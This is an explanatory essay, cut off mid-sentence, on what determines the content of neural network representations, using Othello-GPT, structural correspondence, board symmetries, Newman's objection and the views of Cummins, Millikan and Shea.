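# What a neural network's internal structure represents when it matches several things at once

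## How one internal structure can match several things

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It consists of layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, transforms the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. Programmers do not decide what the numbers passed between layers stand for, but researchers who examine a trained network often find numbers that match something familiar, such as the colours of the discs on a game board or the latitudes of cities. They commonly say that the network represents that thing.

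The same numbers inside a network may match several things at once. In a network trained on the board game Othello, the internal numbers match the colours of the discs, but they also match whose discs they are, which moves are legal and patterns in the lists of moves. Neuroscientists face a similar puzzle about place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Philosophers of mind have long argued about what determines the content of an internal state, meaning what it represents. Some hold that structure alone determines it. Others point to how a system uses the state and how training or evolution shaped it, or to how simply an observer can read the content from it. Some deny that there is a single right answer.

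### Looking inside a network

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally for a particular input. A layer of 512 units produces 512 activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. Researchers can then describe internal states geometrically, as points that lie close together or far apart. In a language model, for example, the points for "country", "town" and "city" may form one cluster, and the points for "income", "payment" and "costs" may form another some distance away (Williams, 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*).

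Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the beginning of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the weights to make the token that did come next more likely. The same procedure works for any sequence of symbols, including the moves in a game. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against concluding that such a network therefore only predicts tokens, because the training objective determines how the output is scored but leaves open what happens inside the network.

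A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. They collect activations for many inputs whose answer they already know, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, then train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations, so it can compute little itself. A more powerful probe may succeed because it computed part of the answer itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about the original Othello experiments. A probe also tests only for the property the researcher chose, and success with one property does not rule out success with another.

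Activations can contain information that has no effect on what the network does. Researchers test for this with interventions, in which they change the activations partway through the computation, let the remaining layers run as usual and look at the output. Suppose a language model correctly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". If erasing the information about singular and plural makes its verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, the model was using that information. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment with this result.

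### Structural correspondence

Philosophers separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. On a paper map, the vehicle is the ink and the content is the territory. In a neural network, the vehicle is an activation, or some part or direction of the activation space, and the content is whatever it represents. Researchers who study the insides of networks often use the word "feature" for both. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues, in which features are sometimes parts of the network that weights connect and sometimes things the network detects, such as dogs' heads. The distinction matters because an experimenter can learn a lot about a vehicle, including its layer and shape, and still not know what it represents.

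A common starting point for that question is the idea that a vehicle resembles what it represents, as a map resembles a country. The resemblance lies in the pattern of relations. Take a set of vehicles with a relation R among them, and a set of items in some domain with a relation S among those. A structural correspondence is a function f that maps the vehicles onto the items in such a way that, for any two vehicles a and b,

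R(a, b) holds if and only if S(f(a), f(b)) holds.

*Understanding Structural Representations* (Artiga, 2026) gives essentially this definition, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea. R and S can be different relations. On a map, being two centimetres apart can correspond to being two kilometres apart, and in a network, distance between activations can correspond to similarity between colours. If f also pairs the vehicles and the items one to one, it is an isomorphism.

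The definition is easy to satisfy. Suppose three activations a, b and c lie along a line in activation space, at positions 0, 1 and 3, and let R be "lies lower on the line than".

| Activation | Position on the line | A town's distance from the coast by road | A year | A word's frequency per million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 5 km | 1900 | 200 |
| b | 1 | 15 km | 1910 | 300 |
| c | 3 | 35 km | 1930 | 500 |

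R holds between a and b, between a and c, and between b and c. If we map the activations to the towns and let S be "is nearer the coast than", S holds between the corresponding towns in each case. Both relations fail in the opposite order, so the activations correspond structurally to the towns. But they correspond in the same way to the years, with S as "is earlier than", and to the words, with S as "is rarer than". Spacing doesn't single out one of the three either, because the gap between b and c is twice the gap between a and b, and the same is true of the towns, the years and the frequencies.

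Each domain that an internal structure matches in this way is a candidate target, meaning something the structure might represent. Target indeterminacy occurs when there are several candidates and the match does not settle which one the structure represents. A larger network with thousands of activations and many relations will match fewer domains by luck, but some of the remaining candidates may be plausible. Williams imagines the points in the activation space of a frog's brain matching the distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy. The asteroids are easy to dismiss as a target, but candidates that are connected with each other and with the task are harder to rule out, and Othello provides several.

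### Othello and Othello-GPT

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of one or more opposing discs lies between it and another of the player's discs. The player then flips the enclosed discs. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must move if they have a legal move and otherwise forfeits the turn. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

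Letters name the rows and numbers the columns. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Black may open with C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between the black discs on C5 and E5 and turns it black. The other legal openings are D6, E3 and F4. A disc may change colour many times during the game, so a list of the moves so far shows directly which squares are occupied, but working out the colours requires following the flips.

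Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on such lists and named it Othello-GPT. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. The network received no board, rules or information about which squares are neighbours. No token marks a forfeited turn, so when a player has to skip, the list continues with the opponent's next move.

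The main training set was 20 million computer-generated games of legal but otherwise random moves. Li and colleagues describe the games as drawn evenly from the ends of the game tree, the branching diagram of all possible games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes them as uniform-random legal play, in which every legal move at a given turn is equally likely. The two descriptions differ slightly because some moves lead to more possible games than others. Under uniform-random play, the best possible prediction gives equal probability to each legal move and none to illegal moves, and nothing else about the position affects the score.

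Training reduced the share of cases in which Othello-GPT's top-ranked move was illegal from 93.29 per cent to 0.01 per cent. To test whether the network had memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. Memorised games cannot explain that, so the network must compute something from the moves. Its activations could represent any of several things while it does so.

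### Four ways in which candidate targets compete

Candidate targets can differ only in which item goes with which label. For example, reflecting the Othello board in the diagonal from A1 to H8 swaps C5 with E3 and D6 with F4, but it leaves the starting position the same and turns every legal game into another legal game. A mapping of a structure onto itself that preserves all its relations, as this one does, is called an automorphism. If an internal structure corresponds to the board under some map f, then applying f followed by the reflection gives an equally good map, which pairs E3 with the internal state that f paired with C5. More detail about how the squares relate to each other cannot favour either map, because the reflection preserves those relations too. The evidence has to come from outside the structure, for example from the fact that the input token for C5 causes that internal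 state. The token is an arbitrary number that stands for a square only because of how people encoded the games.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested the effect of such a relabelling by training one network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled tokens for the squares. The directions in activation space from which probes read the two boards looked unrelated, with an average similarity of about 0.03, where 1 means they point the same way. After the researchers rotated one set of directions to fit the other, the similarity rose to 0.98, while random directions given the same treatment reached only 0.68. The two games had produced nearly the same internal shape, so you can't tell from the shape alone which labelling was in use.

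An internal structure can also match two descriptions that carry the same information. For example, each square on an Othello board can be described as black, white or empty, or as mine, theirs or empty from the point of view of the player about to move. "Mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's turn, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions. But a black disc that nobody flips stays black for the whole game, while it changes between "mine" and "theirs" whenever the turn passes. Activations that contain one description and the turn also contain the other, so finding the information there is not enough to choose between the descriptions. Researchers have to look at its format, meaning how directly a probe can read each description and which of them the later layers use. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that in Othello-GPT, a linear probe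 reaches an accuracy of about 0.75 for black and white and 0.99 for mine and theirs.

When the two candidates are the whole board and the set of legal moves, the legal moves carry less information. Chawla and colleagues define a game by a starting board, a rule V that takes any board to the set of legal next moves, and a rule U that takes a board and a move to the next board. The board and the turn always determine the legal moves, but V discards information, so different boards can allow the same moves. For example, if it is Black's turn and four squares in a row are empty, white, black and black, Black can play on the empty square. Black can also play there if the squares are empty, white, white and black, so the legal moves within this row are the same even though the third disc differs.

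So a probe for legal moves could succeed both on a network that represents the whole board and on one that represents only the moves. A better test uses pairs of positions like the two rows, which have different boards but the same legal moves, and checks whether the activations differ and whether that difference has any effect. There is reason to expect a trained network to keep more than the legal moves, because the disc on the third square may determine, through U, what is legal a few turns later. But the score for the next move depends only on the output of V, so good predictions are weak evidence that the network represents the whole board.

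Candidates can also be nearer and farther links in one causal chain. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about perception. A dog reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the retina sets off activity in the brain. The brain activity varies with the light and the retinal pattern as well as with the dog, so the causal connection alone does not explain why the activity should be about the dog. Language models trained only on text are at the end of a longer chain. The layout of the world influences what people write, their writing determines how often words occur together, and those frequencies shape the network's weights. If activations for city names match the positions of the cities, they may also match co-occurrence statistics (how often pairs of names appear near each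 other in text). Williams points out that the match with the world could then be a side effect of the match with the text.

More games of Othello can't show whether a network represents disc colours or whose discs they are, because the translation between the two holds in every possible game. More data can help show whether a network represents the world or text, because text follows the world only roughly. Williams suggests, for example, that "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with the name of the actual capital, Canberra. Where the world and the text differ like this, researchers can compare the network's activations with each. They can also intervene to make the activations match the world or the text more closely, and see which change improves the network's performance more.

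### What the phrase "world model" leaves open

Researchers often report such results by saying that a network has a world model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) examines the hypothesis that networks trained on Othello moves learn a model of the game, including the board's layout. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes Othello-GPT as first updating its world model of the board and then using that model to predict the legal moves.

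The strength of the claim that a network has a "world model" depends on how the term is defined, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) remarks that it has no precise definition. Chawla and colleagues use it for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. That excludes a network that tracks only the legal moves. It allows a network to represent either each disc's colour or whether the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, because one can reconstruct the board from either once one knows the turn. Taken literally, the definition also includes a bare copy of the move list, since anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the board from that.

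Millière and Buckner's definition is more demanding, since it requires a world model to preserve the structure of the system's environment and also to affect what the system does. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) requires that the network's computation pass through a representation of the process that generates the data, and adds checks that this representation is not a trivial consequence of the data or the task. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network converts the camera image into a position on a floor plan and uses that position to steer.

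Readers told that a network has a world model can expect different things from it depending on which thing the model represents. If a language model's map of cities is a map of how people write about cities, it should be wrong where that writing is misleading, as it may be for Sydney and Canberra. A network that tracks the whole Othello board has the information needed to work out which player is ahead, which the legal moves alone would not provide.

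## The view that structure alone fixes what is represented

One response to target indeterminacy is to accept it and hold that an internal structure represents everything it matches. The philosopher Robert Cummins defended a theory of this kind in the 1990s. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, summarises it as the view that a representation equally represents everything to which it is isomorphic. On this theory, what a structure represents doesn't depend on how a system uses it or came to have it.

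Few philosophers hold that structure alone fixes what is represented. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin distinguishes what makes an internal state a representation from what makes it represent one thing rather than another. Most philosophers who compare internal states to maps use structure to explain the first. Facchin finds only one clear case, Cummins's 1996 book, in which map-like structure is meant to explain the second.

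### Content and target

Cummins's *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) starts from the fact that representations can be mistaken. His example is a chess program that stores each position as a grid, with a symbol in the cell for each occupied square. While looking ahead, the program needs a grid for the position that a certain series of moves would produce. Suppose it instead builds a grid for a slightly different position, which is a stalemate. The program then treats the moves as leading to stalemate and rejects one of them for that reason.

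The grid matches the stalemate position, but the program needed a grid of another position. Cummins calls the position that the grid matches its content, and the position that the program needed its target. (So far, "candidate target" has meant a candidate for what Cummins calls content, so what he calls the target is better called the intended target.) Structure fixes the content, while function fixes the intended target. For example, a chess program might treat whatever grid it finds in a variable named CURRENT_POSITION as the current position. The same grid can then be correct in that variable and an error in another.

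Cummins argues that content and intended target must be able to vary independently, because "error lives in the gap between target and content". If a grid represented the position after certain moves simply because the program used it as that position, the program could never get the position wrong.

The three activations matched towns, years and word frequencies equally well, so the theory implies that they represent all three. If a network uses the activations to plan journeys, the towns are the intended target, but the years and frequencies are still part of the content.

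### Why base content on structure?

O'Brien (2015), in *How Does Mind Matter?*, uses the example of a thermostat to argue that structure fixes what is represented. The thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools and, at a set temperature, closes the circuit that lights the furnace. The temperature causes the bending, and the amount of bending also corresponds to the temperature, so a theory of content could start from either relation. O'Brien argues that the furnace would still come on at the right times if the strip's curvature matched the temperature without being caused by it, but not if the temperature heated the strip without changing its shape. O'Brien concludes that the correspondence explains the thermostat's success, and that the causal link matters only because it maintains the correspondence.

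O'Brien credits *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation* (O'Brien and Opie, 2004) with distinguishing two kinds of relations among vehicles that can mirror a domain: physical relations, such as one strip shape being more curved than another, and causal relations. Both kinds occur in neural networks, where one can compare distances between activations or the weights that connect units.

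On the structural view, a representation can also have content that its user cannot yet exploit. A map represents hills even if its user can follow the roads but has not learned to read the contour lines. *Representation and unexploited content* argues that an adequate theory for cognitive science must allow for such content, and that theories which derive content from biological function do not. A structural theory does, because an isomorphism holds whether or not anything uses it.

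This view is attractive for language models trained only on text because structure requires no direct contact with the things described. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns relations between words and the world. He points out that models arrange words similarly enough across languages for a program to match the words of two languages and extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. He argues that this would not have worked if models had learned only syntax or inferential semantics.

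Søgaard says the models have what he calls weak referential semantics, because the alignment links them to another representation of the world, such as an image model's, and not to the world itself. He thinks structure suits colour words, but that proper names depend more naturally on the chain of speakers who passed the name on. He also appeals to the requirement that a system use the correspondence.

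### Newman's argument

The classic objection to purely structural claims comes from Newman (1928). Bertrand Russell had held that our knowledge of the external world is knowledge of its structure. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman replied that this amounts to almost nothing, because any collection with the right number of things has relations that form any given structure.

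To prove this, we can pair the three activations a, b and c, ordered by the relation "lies lower on the line than", with any three objects, say a teapot, a bicycle and the Moon, in that order. We then define a relation S that holds from the teapot to the bicycle, from the teapot to the Moon, from the bicycle to the Moon, and in no other case. By construction, S holds between two of the objects exactly when "lies lower than" holds between the corresponding activations. The same method works for a million items. *Is Structure Not Enough* applies this result to Russell and concludes that if we claim only that some relations with a certain structure exist among the things in the world, the only part of the claim left for observation to settle is how many things there are.

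S is an artificial relation, so an obvious reply is to allow only genuine ones. Søgaard argues that the relation inside a language model is fixed in advance, since researchers compare words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors (the lists of numbers that the model assigns to them). That doesn't help by itself, because Newman's trick is to invent the relation on the world's side. Søgaard also argues that the relations in a world model must be interpretable, like distance in space or time, or one thing being a kind of another. This excludes the teapot, but the choice of domain then rests partly on human judgement about which relations are interpretable, rather than on structure alone.

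Millikan makes the same objection to Cummins, who writes as if a street map either is or is not isomorphic to Chicago. A sheet of paper has indefinitely many parts, with indefinitely many relations among them, so the question has no answer until someone specifies which parts and relations count.

A defender of structural content may be able to specify which relations count, both in the network and in what it represents, perhaps because some relations are more natural than others. Even then, structure fixes content at most up to isomorphism, so it cannot determine which of several things with the same structure the network represents.

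### How symmetries limit what structure can identify

Let f be an isomorphism from a set of internal states to a domain. Applying f and then any automorphism of the domain gives an equally good isomorphism, as with the reflected Othello board. Every other isomorphism h between the two structures arises this way, because undoing f and then applying h maps the domain to itself with its relations intact, which is an automorphism. The number of equally good ways to match the states to the domain is therefore the number of automorphisms of the domain.

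A graph consists of nodes and edges that link pairs of nodes. In the path 1–2–3, for example, where the only relation is sharing an edge, node 2 is the only node with two neighbours, so we can identify it from the structure alone. Swapping nodes 1 and 3 leaves the structure unchanged, so any description in terms of edges that fits one also fits the other.

A square is more ambiguous, with 4 × 2 = 8 automorphisms. The first corner can go to any of the four corners, and one of its neighbours can then go to either side of it, which fixes the positions of the other two. Four of the automorphisms are rotations, including the one that leaves everything in place, and four are reflections. Since an automorphism can take any corner to any other, structure alone doesn't distinguish between the corners.

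Another graph has a central node with three arms, which are one, two and three nodes long. The centre is the only node with three neighbours, and the arms all differ in length, so the only automorphism leaves all seven nodes where they are. Each node has a description that fits no other node, such as "the far end of the two-node arm".

An optimistic defender of this view can reply that large, complicated structures are usually irregular, and that each part of an irregular structure can be identified by its relations to the others. Suppose we build a graph with 100 nodes by tossing a coin for each possible edge. Two given nodes can be swapped without changing the graph only if they have the same neighbours among the other 98, which has a probability of 1 in 2⁹⁸. Across all 4,950 pairs, the chance that any can be swapped is less than 1 in 10²⁵. Any particular rearrangement that moves more nodes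 is even less likely to leave the graph unchanged, and such a graph almost certainly has no symmetry.

### The symmetries of Othello

Board games are more symmetrical than random graphs. Suppose someone rewrote the rules of Othello with the words "black" and "white" exchanged throughout. White would then start on Black's usual squares and move first. Exactly the same lists of moves would be legal, because the lists contain only squares, not colours. Othello-GPT was trained only on such lists, so if one of its internal states corresponds to the black discs, structure can at most make that state represent the first player's discs.

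The squares are ambiguous too. The board has the eight symmetries of a square, and the table shows what each does to the starting discs and to C5, one of Black's four legal opening moves.

| Symmetry of the board | D4 (black at the start) goes to | Starting colours | C5 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything in place | D4 | Preserved | C5 |
| Half turn | E5 | Preserved | F4 |
| Reflection in the diagonal A1–H8 | D4 | Preserved | E3 |
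| Reflection in the diagonal A8–H1 | E5 | Preserved | D6 |
| Quarter turn that takes A1 to A8 | D5 | Exchanged | E6 |
| Quarter turn that takes A1 to H1 | E4 | Exchanged | D3 |
| Reflection that swaps A1 with A8 | D5 | Exchanged | C4 |
| Reflection that swaps A1 with H1 | E4 | Exchanged | F5 |

Four of the board's eight symmetries preserve the starting position, including its colours, and so turn every legal game into a legal game. Each maps C5 to a different one of Black's four possible opening moves. The other four map C5 to squares where Black cannot open, and renaming the colours doesn't fix this, because the lists of moves don't record colours. If players choose at random among the legal moves, the first four symmetries also preserve each game's probability. So however many such games a network sees, the lists can at best identify the squares up to these four relabellings.

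Structure still provides a good deal of information. The 60 playable squares fall into twelve groups of four and six pairs, and structure can distinguish squares in different groups. For example, it can distinguish the corner A1 from the corner A8, because only A1 lies on the diagonal with Black's starting discs, but it cannot distinguish A1 from H8. Knowing from an outside source which token stands for C5 would settle the rest, because every relabelling except the one that leaves all squares in place moves C5.

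Li and colleagues trained a copy of Othello-GPT without any games that open on C5. This leaves the training set with no symmetry, because C5 is the only one of the four opening squares on which no game begins, so every token has a unique role. If the games that open on E3 had been removed instead, the resulting set would be the reflection of the first in the diagonal A1–H8, and the same lists of token numbers could come from either set. Removing the symmetry within one domain therefore leaves two domains with the same structure.

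### Recovering what scrambled neurons stand for

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested the optimistic reply on networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network takes a 784-pixel image as input and has two middle layers of 50 units and ten output neurons, one for each digit. Lässig trained a thousand networks in the ordinary way and a thousand with dropout, which randomly switched off a fifth of the middle-layer units during training, and used a thousand untrained networks as a control.

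The task was to work out which output neuron stood for which digit after someone had shuffled the neurons. Each output neuron has 50 incoming weights. Lässig compared these weights for every pair of output neurons and recorded the cosine similarities in a ten-by-ten table. As a key, he averaged the tables of five networks whose neurons were in a known order. For each of ten test networks, a program then tried all 3,628,800 possible orderings of the neurons. If K is the key and T is the table of the test network, it chose the ordering σ that minimised

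the sum, over all i and j, of (K(i, j) − T(σ(i), σ(j)))².

The program identified every neuron in the test networks trained with dropout, 38 per cent in ordinary networks and 12 per cent in untrained ones. Guessing would give 10 per cent. Yet the ordinary networks classified digits about as well as those trained with dropout. The ordinary networks' similarity tables had near-symmetries, meaning that many wrong orderings fitted the key almost as well as the right one. So a network can do its job well even when the relations among its output neurons are little help in identifying them.

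The untrained networks show that a lack of symmetry is not enough to fix what a structure represents. Ten neurons with random weights almost never have an exact symmetry, but the similarities between them are unrelated to digits, so there was no right match to find. A lack of symmetry guarantees that a structure fits a domain in at most one way, but the structure may not fit at all.

Lässig also repeated the matching with fewer neurons. With two, the program had to do exactly as well as a coin toss, because the similarity between two neurons is the same in both directions and swapping them changes nothing, as with the two ends of the three-node path. Performance relative to chance rose steadily as neurons were added, reaching ten times chance with all ten. The method also transferred between networks whose middle layers differed in size.

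In another test, Lässig trained a separate network on 800 of these classifiers to name a shuffled neuron's digit. Its accuracy was about 75 per cent for classifiers trained with dropout and 25 per cent for those trained ordinarily. Accuracy dropped substantially when the network received only that neuron's similarities to the other nine, without the similarities among the nine, so a neuron's identity depended on the whole pattern.

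The relations among input neurons also carried information about the image. A network could use them to predict how far a shuffled input neuron's pixel lay from the centre. Its predictions accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in ordinary networks and 70 per cent in those trained with dropout. But a pixel and its mirror image are equally far from the centre, so this result doesn't show that the relations distinguish left from right.

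### Matching images and text without pairs

Lässig's networks were small and all learned the same task. Researchers have since tried to match large networks that learned from different kinds of data. An image model assigns each picture a vector, called an embedding, and a language model does the same for each piece of text. If the embeddings of dog pictures lie close to those of cat pictures and far from those of aeroplane pictures, and the embeddings of the corresponding texts are arranged similarly, a program might line up the two sets of embeddings without data on which text belongs to which picture.

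*RankAlign* (2026) studies a version of this problem much like the digit experiment. The program receives groups of images, each group showing one kind of thing, and an unordered list of concepts. It computes the similarities among the image groups and among the concepts, then searches for the pairing that makes the two sets of similarities agree best. The images have no captions, but the program is given the list of candidate concepts.

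*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports matches between seven image models and three language models, all trained independently. Error is the share of items placed closer than the correct match, so zero is perfect and random placement gives about a half. On a standard collection of captioned photographs, the paper's method averaged 0.154, against 0.223 for an earlier method. With 1,000 captions to choose from, an error of 0.154 would put roughly 150 wrong captions ahead of the right one. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, scores 0.0006.

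The alignment could also classify some images using only the names of the categories. With ten categories, it put 47.4 per cent of images in the right one. With 100 categories, the right one was among its first five guesses for 30.1 per cent of images in one collection and 26.5 per cent in another, compared with 5 per cent by chance. Alignment worked better when the geometries of the two spaces were more similar. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) aims for greater reliability by using collections of models instead of single pairs.

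These results count against the suspicion that structural matches between networks are as easy to obtain as those in Newman's objection. The program recovered many correct pairings even though it could not invent relations to produce a match. The results also support Søgaard's claim that the spaces of language models line up with other representations. But a successful match shows only that two models share a structure, and in a language model that structure could still be about word statistics.

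### Two domains with the same structure

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the domain, as Lässig says explicitly. He measures ambiguity as H(I|R), the uncertainty about the interpretation I that remains once one knows the relational structure R. Ten equally likely digits give an uncertainty of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and perfect matching reduces it to zero. But the experiments measured H(I|R, C), where the context C includes the dataset and the kind of thing to be decoded. The program was set up to identify digits and had a key made from networks with labelled neurons.

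Lässig thinks this limitation is practical. A classifier given only the relations among the output neurons could distinguish networks trained on digits from those trained on pictures of clothing, with 99.8 per cent accuracy for dropout and 84.3 per cent for ordinary training. He suggests that a universal decoder trained on many kinds of networks could perhaps infer the context from structure too. But the classifier could separate digits from clothing because they gave rise to different structures. If two equally likely domains have the same structure, R is the same for both, and at least one bit of uncertainty remains however rich the structure is. A universal decoder might learn that one domain is more common among networks than the other, but it would then be relying on a fact about networks in general rather than on the structure it was decoding.

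Suppose a country's alphabet has ten letters shaped exactly like our digits. If someone there trains a network on the same images, sorted into the same ten classes, with the same random starting weights, the result is the same network. But its neuron for the shape "3" stands, if anything, for a letter, whereas ours stands for a numeral. The relations among the neurons may well fit shapes better than numbers, since 3 looks more like 8 than like 4 although it is closer to 4 in value, but they can't fit numerals better than letters, because they are the same in both networks.

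A structure with few symmetries can still match more than one system. The irregular graph with seven nodes could be a map of a small railway network or a diagram of which people in an office know each other. In either case, the structure determines which particular station or person each node stands for, but not whether the nodes stand for stations or people.

O'Brien concedes that even the curvatures of a thermostat's bimetallic strip correspond both to room temperatures and to any other set of things with the same pattern of relations. He proposes that behaviour determines which set the strip represents. The thermostat's dispositions tie the strip to the temperature of the surrounding air, and resemblance then determines which temperature each curvature represents. This account is workable, but it abandons the view that structure alone fixes what is represented.

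Cummins can keep the view because he doesn't rely on structure to single out one target. On his account, the strip represents everything its structure matches, and function selects the intended target. The question of what a network models then becomes one about function rather than content. Symmetries also remain a problem. According to Millikan, Cummins counts the application of a structure to its intended target as correct whenever the two are isomorphic, even if the structure is upside down for whatever has to use it.

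Suppose Black opens on C5, but a network's internal board shows the position that would have followed E3. The two positions are mirror images, so the internal board is isomorphic to the actual position and is therefore correct on Cummins's theory. But White's legal replies to C5 are C4, C6 and E6. If the later layers read the internal board in their usual way, they will predict D3, F3 and F5, which are all illegal. Millikan concludes that content requires a definite rule for reading the structure. On her view, that rule is set by how evolution or learning has designed the structure's user to read it.

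## The view that use and training history fix what is represented

Millikan holds that a structure has content only if something reads it in a definite way. Many philosophers have developed a similar idea into a theory of which candidate target a structure represents. On their view, a structure represents the domain whose correspondence with it the system exploits. A system exploits a correspondence when it uses it and this helps explain why the system succeeds at its task. Artiga (2026) lists at least ten works that treat such use as part of what makes an internal structure a clear case of representation. The theory needs an exact account of what it takes to use a correspondence if it is also to settle what the structure represents.

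### Exploited correspondence

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under some mapping, to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India. The Survey of India was still a major achievement because it produced maps on which an easily seen relation, distance on paper, matches a relation that mattered to the colonial government, distance on the ground.

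Shea generalises this. Let V be a relation among vehicles and H a relation among the items in some domain. A structural correspondence between the two is exploitable if

- processing in the system is systematically sensitive to V, and
- H and the items matter to the system, given the tasks it performs.

The correspondence fixes content if it also explains how the system performs those tasks, and explains it directly rather than through another correspondence. In that case, when the relation V holds between two vehicles, they represent that the relation H holds between the corresponding items.

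Vervet monkeys have one alarm call for eagles, another for leopards and a third for snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the calls that matches "is usually higher than". But the monkeys respond to each call separately and never compare them. Shea concludes that the calls don't represent anything about height, even though the correspondence is perfect.

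The two conditions also exclude the relation we invented between a teapot, a bicycle and the Moon to illustrate Newman's argument. Søgaard excluded such relations by requiring that people be able to interpret them. Shea requires only that the relation matter to what the system does, which leaves less to human judgement, provided we can identify the system's tasks.

### Causal sensitivity

Williams applies this theory to language models and divides it into two questions. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether the internal relation affects later processing. The second, success relevance, is whether the system does well because the relation matches a particular domain.

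Williams uses an example from Shea that fails the test of causal sensitivity. In it, slight differences in colour among someone's neurons happen to match some relation among things around that person. No process in the brain takes these differences as input, so the colours represent nothing. Real cases can be harder to judge. The arrangement of neurons in the primary visual cortex matches the layout of the retina, but according to Shea, neuroscientists still debate whether later processing depends on where those neurons are.

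The condition concerns relations between vehicles, and many experiments on networks do not test these relations. Intervening on a single activation can show that the network uses that activation, but not that the network uses the distance between that activation and any other.

An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), which Williams describes, comes closer. The researchers gave language models a prompt that named Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the model added a vector to its activations, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then extracted this vector and added it to the activations for other prompts, where it changed the output from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu".

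The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. It often moved the capital up the model's ranking of possible next words without making it the answer. It worked more reliably on some other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense.

These results are good evidence that the step from a country's activation to its capital's affects what the model outputs. They don't show where the model gets the vector for that step. Williams speculates that the model may compute the difference between the activations for "France" and "Paris" and apply it to "Poland". Even if the model is sensitive to this relation, it may not be sensitive to others, such as how close any two activations are, so researchers would have to test each relation separately.

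### Success relevance

Even if a network's processing is sensitive to a relation among its internal states, that relation may match many domains. For example, the distances between points in a frog's activation space might match the distances between remote asteroids. The frog's processing might be sensitive to the distances in its activation space, but the asteroids don't affect whether it eats.

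Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, interpret success relevance as a causal claim. They adopt a theory on which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, intervening to change X alone would change Y. Here X is how closely an internal structure matches a domain, and Y is how well the system performs. For example, a rat that has learned a maze may have an internal map of it. If researchers could distort the map, the rat should get worse at finding food as the distortion increased.

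A critic can object that the match changes only when the map or the maze does, so the map's structure alone may cause the rat's success. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that changing the map changes what the rat does, but whether this helps or harms the rat depends on the maze. If someone rebuilt the maze to suit the distorted map, the rat would find food as easily as before. A good match leads to success in any maze, which no particular map can do.

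We can apply this to the three activations that matched towns, years and word frequencies equally well. Suppose a network controls a van based on the coast and sends it to the town whose activation is lowest on the line. This is the nearest town, 5 km away. If a road closes and that town is now 20 km away, the activations no longer match the towns, and the network performs worse because the van drives 20 km when it could have driven 15. If a historian redates the event of 1900 to 1920, the activations no longer match the years, but the deliveries are unaffected. So the match with the towns, unlike the match with the years, is relevant to this network's success.

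Gładziejewski and Miłkowski claim only that a closer match improves performance within a certain range. They point out that a very detailed map takes longer to use, and that a model fitted too closely to past data may predict new cases badly.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also disagree with O'Brien about the thermostat. Suppose we altered its metal strip so that its shape at 33°C resembled its shape at 17°C more than its shape at 34°C. The thermostat would still work, provided that each shape set the furnace correctly for its temperature. The order of the shapes is therefore irrelevant, and they classify the strip as a mere detector. Facchin (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, argues that detectors are harder to distinguish from structural representations than this suggests, because some detectors meet all the usual conditions for being a structural representation. He concludes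 that meeting those conditions does not make something a representation. If he is right, discovering which domain a structure helps a system deal with would not show that the structure represents anything.

### When one match is a by-product of another

Two correspondences can be linked so that one comes free with the other. Suppose that a function f maps activations to words, and that a relation R holds between two activations exactly when a relation T holds between the words, where T is some pattern of use in text. Suppose also that a function g maps the words to cities, and that T holds between two words exactly when S holds between the cities. Then

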